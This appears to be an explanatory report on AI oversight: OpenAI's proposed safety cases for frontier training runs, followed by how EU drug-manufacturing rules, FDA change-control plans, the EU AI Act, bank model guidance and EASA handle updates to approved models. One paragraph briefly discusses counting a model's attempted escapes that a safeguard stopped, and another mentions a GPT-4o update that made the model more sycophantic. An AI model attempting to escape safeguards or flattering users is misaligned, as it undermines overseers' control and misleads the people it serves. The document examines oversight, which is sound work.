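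OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

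*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the checks on that documentation. A colleague who did not write it must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. Newly discovered problems that could invalidate the argument trigger a plan to pause the affected runs.

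The dissent is the most useful of these ideas, since it gives someone a job that nobody had in the Nimrod case. Its value depends on whether a dissenter can stop a run that the company badly wants, and all three people with a veto work for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's account from November mentions safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review before each stage, up to public release.

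In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about the habit of enumerating risks, which also leaves gaps in the classifier's table. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sound, because a company that counts only successful escapes learns little about how often only its last layer of protection worked.

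He also quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who takes OpenAI's position to be that the training must go ahead and the company will try to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should be allowed to train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Under the 3/n rule, no amount of testing can support a literal guarantee, so any workable version of his condition needs a stated level of acceptable risk and someone with the authority to set it.

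OpenAI has since proposed shared standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

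## How do regulators let an approved model change?

Suppose the tablet manufacturer starts using its classifier in January and by June has 5,000 new photographs that would help the classifier find more cracks. A retrained version might protect patients better, but the test results on file are for the January version. Regulators can handle this in three ways. They can admit only frozen models and treat each retrained version as a new candidate, approve a set of changes in advance, or have someone judge each change when it comes.

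### Frozen models in medicine factories

Makers of medicines must follow rules called good manufacturing practice, or GMP. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, an addition to its GMP guidelines that covers artificial intelligence, and took comments until October. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft jointly with PIC/S to keep standards aligned worldwide, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The annex could apply widely, because factories outside the European Union must meet EU rules if they export there (Drapeau 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

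The draft treats an application as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic models in critical applications, which excludes generative AI and language models. The tablet classifier is clearly critical, and it qualifies as long as its weights stay fixed and its output is repeatable. Staff may still use a language model for non-critical work, such as drafting a training leaflet, if a qualified person takes responsibility for the result. But if the manufacturer relies on the batch reports to decide whether to sell a batch, it could hardly call them non-critical, and its staff would have to stop using the language model to write them.

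While the model in use stays frozen, the manufacturer can retrain the classifier away from the line, test the new version and install it under change control. The draft applies change control to the model, the software around it, the production process and the objects in front of the camera. For each change, the manufacturer must evaluate whether the model needs a new test, and must fully justify any decision not to run one. A new blue coating on the objects would therefore require an evaluation, even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

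The rules on test data are the strictest. PIC/S wants developers never to have had access to the test photographs, and an audit trail to log everyone who opens or changes them. The tablets in the final test generally must not have appeared in training either, even in a different photograph. If a small firm can't separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The manufacturer must also record how often it has used the test data. An auditor could use that record to estimate how much less reliable repeated testing has made the test set, but the draft sets no limit on reuse.

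The draft covers training data in much less detail. The Commission lists the quality of that data among its emphases, but the text has two sections on test data and none on training data. Commenters commonly asked for a section on training data and bias, according to *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Bioprocess Online's interview with Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors.

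The main argument for freezing an approved model is that a test result describes only the version tested. Drapeau calls a system's approved state a claim about continuity, because yesterday's evidence counts today only if today's system is sufficiently connected to yesterday's. A classifier that learned every night would weaken that connection daily. Comparing two similar versions takes nearly five hours of expert labelling, so testing 30 nightly versions would take 140 hours a month. Nightly learning also needs correct labels. If the classifier learned from its own verdicts, every cracked tablet it accepted would enter the training set labelled as good.

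But a frozen model can get worse without changing. Suppose the classifier catches 99 per cent of the cracks that the present presses make and 70 per cent of those from a new press. When the new press accounts for a fifth of all cracks, the overall rate falls to

0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 70 = 93.2 per cent

For this reason, the draft requires regular monitoring of both the model's performance and its inputs. Software can check the inputs within minutes by comparing the colours and shapes in today's photographs with those in the approved range. Checking performance takes longer, because experts have to find and label cracked tablets to measure the share of cracks the model catches.

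*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online, describes how a European drug company used an AI tool in a setting it wasn't trained for and at first missed the resulting errors. The tool rated the severity of production problems, and the quality team approved each rating. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Reports from there lacked words such as "sterile", so the tool rated every problem medium or low, although some were high-risk. Each rating looked reasonable by itself, and reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

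### Objections from industry, and a possible retreat

Drug companies object mainly to the exclusion of whole technologies. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug makers, calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. IFPMA would rather adapt existing rules and base requirements on how much a decision depends on the model and what happens if the model is wrong. It also argues that factories are a relatively safe place to use AI because manufacturing data is rarely personal and companies already work under strict quality rules.

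Most factory models are locked today, but IFPMA suggests that regulators could accept plans, agreed beforehand, that set performance criteria for updated algorithms. Cuddy notes that a recent revision of EU law on changes to authorised medicines gives such plans a legal basis. Regulators could therefore use a familiar tool to relax the freeze. Some of IFPMA's other evidence doesn't bear on the exclusion. For example, it observes that learned models can reject fewer good products than older inspection software, but the draft already allows a static classifier to do this.

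EMA received about 1,300 comments on the annex. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked it to allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework, and the regulators took no position, according to EMA (2026). McGhee (2026) gives a higher figure of 5,600 comments in *Innovation and Regulation*, an unofficial summary of a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting. That figure may include comments on two related drafts published at the same time. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports about 2,900 on one of them alone.

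By May, Cuddy was describing the drafting group's task as deciding whether the text could distinguish models by their effect on patients and products instead of by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. EMA then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June and a closed review by the drafting group on 1 July. Besides randomness, the questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* cover how guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do) stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

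EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry and professional associations as leading all six topics. The associations know the factories, but many of their members also want permission to use the technology. The closed session mattered because the drafting group had to weigh these interested parties' claims about guardrails.

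In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, so the exclusion of language models is the published position but is not yet in force.

### Is determinism the right criterion?

Determinism doesn't reduce a model's error rate. For example, the draft would admit a repeatable classifier that misses 1 per cent of cracked tablets, but exclude one that misses only 0.5 per cent in every large test because its verdicts vary by chance.

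The requirement for deterministic output also fails to separate language models from classifiers, because engineers can make a language model's output repeatable. The draft presents its exclusion of language models as a consequence of this requirement, but anyone who wants to keep them out of critical work needs a better reason than randomness.

Drapeau doubts that determinism is the issue, because the drug industry already validates biological tests whose results vary, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. In his view, language models are difficult because several other problems combine. A manufacturer can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the model wasn't trained on the test cases. The model's explanation of an answer may not match how it produced the answer. A high probability for a word doesn't mean that the statement is true. And if a supplier runs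 the model, the manufacturer may not be able to freeze it.

Not all of these problems apply to every language model. A manufacturer that runs a model with published weights on its own servers can freeze the model. The manufacturer can also partly secure independent test data, because the draft allows data collected after training ended. Reports on production problems from after the model's release can't have been in its training set, although very similar reports might have been. The other two problems are harder to avoid. The classifier shares them to some extent, since it too can make confident errors, and feature attributions are weak evidence of how it works.

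According to McGhee, Alstrup's group has considered replacing the word "critical" with a focus on errors that have a high impact and are hard to detect. Such a rule could be stricter than the present draft about the deterministic classifier, because a cracked tablet that it accepts may go unnoticed until a patient opens the packet. It could also be more lenient about some uses of the language model, such as writing batch reports, where a wrong reject count is easy to detect.

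Alstrup's talk described three options for language models in critical applications: keep excluding them, require a person to check the output, or rely on technical guardrails. He warned that people checking AI output become less watchful over time, especially if it is usually right. The draft already allows a form of human checking for the models it permits. A manufacturer may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then train that person and monitor how consistently they work, as with any manual process. This may take more work than it saves. If 1 per cent of reports are wrong, a reviewer who reads 200 a week and catches four in five of the errors will still let through about 20 wrong reports a year. The manufacturer can learn that figure only by planting errors in the reports.

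Drapeau suggests approving a person for a particular system, version and use, instead of approving the person or the model alone. An update to the model would then also call the reviewer's approval into question, because the new version may make errors the reviewer has never practised finding.

US drug regulators also rely mainly on human review. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and production records without checking them properly. The letter required an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) objects that this requirement doesn't specify how much review is enough. If a quality manager has to check a reliable tool as closely as an unreliable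 one, the firm gains little from improving the tool.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. The maker describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which is part of the application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can install those changes without a new application for each one. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022. The agency explains what it expects for AI-enabled devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application.

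As an invented example, take a program that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. The FDA has authorised it for adults and for X-ray machines from one company. The plan would have three parts:

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the X-ray program |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on new X-rays to find more collapsed lungs; use with machines from a second company |
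| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect and label X-rays, retrain the model, test it, and install or withdraw an update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of both together, and how the protocol limits the risks |

The changes in the description generally have to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker couldn't use this plan to turn the program into one that diagnoses lung cancer without a radiologist. The description also has to be specific enough for a reviewer to check, such as "retrain the same network on X-rays from at least five more hospitals, with a minimum detection rate of 90 per cent" rather than "improve performance".

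The modification protocol contains most of the detail. It might require three radiologists to label each X-ray, keep all of one patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data, and forbid changes to the network's structure. It also has to state what counts as a pass. Suppose the maker must show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version finds at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs. In a test with 600 such X-rays, it finds 558, or 93 per cent. The standard error is

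√(0.93 × 0.07 / 600) ≈ 0.0104

and the lower limit is 0.93 − 1.645 × 0.0104, or about 91.3 per cent. The retrained version passes on the original machines.

For the second company's machines, the maker has only 100 X-rays showing collapsed lungs, and the program finds 91 of them. The lower limit is about 86.3 per cent, so the program fails, even though 91 per cent is above the minimum. If the program kept finding 91 per cent, the maker would need about 2,200 such X-rays to pass. The maker can't lower the minimum now, because the FDA authorised the criterion along with the plan. It can collect more X-rays, or leave that change out and record the failure.

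The impact assessment covers how changes can interfere with each other. Training on X-rays from the new machines might make the model rely on a difference in contrast, which would make it worse on X-rays from the old machines. The maker could guard against this by testing the model separately on X-rays from each group of machines after every update, with a minimum score for each. The protocol should also explain how users will learn of any trouble an update causes in hospitals despite these tests, and how the maker will restore the previous version.

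A plan can still allow a slow decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the plan accepts an update whose detection rate for collapsed lungs is up to one percentage point lower than its predecessor's, because small differences may be due to chance. After ten such updates, the rate could fall from 90 to 80 per cent even though every update passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in 2021 under the name "bio-creep". The maker can prevent it by comparing every update with the version the FDA first authorised. US law guards against a similar decline across products. If a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older one with a PCCP, it must compare its device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan.

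The FDA authorised one of the first such plans in 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. An authorisation shows that the agency found the procedure acceptable, but is weaker evidence about the later updates, because the maker tests and installs those itself and keeps the records in its own quality system.

The approach suits models with one task and a clear right answer. For a general language model, the maker would have to name in advance the abilities that an update might damage. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy, so the update that made the model more sycophantic would have passed under a plan that used the same tests.

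### Changes judged when they come

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

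The Act also lets providers plan some changes in advance. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. This resembles a PCCP, but an authority doesn't necessarily approve the plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems, and national authorities can check them later. The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs are reused as training data.

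Suppose a company retrains its recruitment program on last year's applications, a change it hadn't planned for. The program is as accurate overall as before, but it now ranks qualified applicants over 50 lower. The company can't tell from the training code whether this affects compliance, so it has to test the program on different groups of applicants before it knows which legal procedure applies. If it tests only overall accuracy, it may sincerely conclude that the change isn't substantial. Customers can face the same question, because an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought takes on the provider's duties.

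These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. Their effect on medicines was still uncertain in June, when EMA and the national medicines agencies asked the Commission to work out what the final text would mean for them.

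US banks have judged changes to their models for longer than most industries. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance, SR 11-7, which covers any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, from a simple formula for loan defaults to a neural network. It centers on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get a model changed. These reviewers examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Under the guidance, banks should review each model at least once a year and validate material changes, but they decide which changes are material.

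A bank can compare its model's predictions with outcomes because it eventually learns which borrowers default. The tablet manufacturer mostly lacks this evidence. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14 if the borrowers default independently. A count of 260 would be over four standard deviations above that. This could mean that the model has got worse, but in a recession many borrowers default together, so the independent reviewer has to look for the cause. The bank also never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

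In April 2026 the US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that puts more emphasis on matching a bank's model risk management to the level of risk. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank may still use generative AI, but has to design suitable controls under its general duty to manage risk. The draft Annex 22 also excludes generative AI, but it instructs drug makers not to use the technology for critical work.

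In European aviation, an aircraft's maker classifies each design change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and an approved design organisation can usually approve it itself. Major changes generally need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If the maker retrained a network that helps pilots recognise a runway, it would have to show by testing that the new weights have no such effect before it could call the change minor.

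EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers machine-learning components in systems that assist or work with people, provided training ends before the system enters service. It calls for the maker to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data covers them, and verify the model both after training and in the form that runs on the aircraft's computer, because converting the model to that form can alter its results. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. Under EASA's approach, an airline could record data in flight, but the maker would have to retrain the component on the ground and put the new version through the procedure for design changes.

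| Sector | May the model change in use? | Who decides on a change? | Main evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine manufacture, EU | Not in critical applications; the manufacturer may install a retrained version under change control | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Tests on independent data, or a full justification for not retesting | Draft as of November 2026 |
| Medical devices, US | Yes, within an authorised plan | The FDA authorises the plan; the maker applies it | Tests and pass marks set in the plan | Binding statute, non-binding guidance |
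| High-risk AI, EU | Yes, if the provider planned the change in the original assessment | The provider, in some cases with an outside assessor; authorities can check | Technical documentation; a new assessment after a substantial modification | Binding law, but these duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Bank models, US | Yes | The bank, with independent reviewers; supervisors examine its work | Review of the design, monitoring, comparison with outcomes | Non-binding guidance, revised in 2026, that does not cover generative AI |
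| Aircraft, EU | No, under EASA's concept paper | EASA for major changes, an approved design organisation for most minor ones | Proof that the data covers the operating conditions; tests of the trained and installed model | Binding rules on design changes; non-binding concept paper and a 2025 proposal for learned components |
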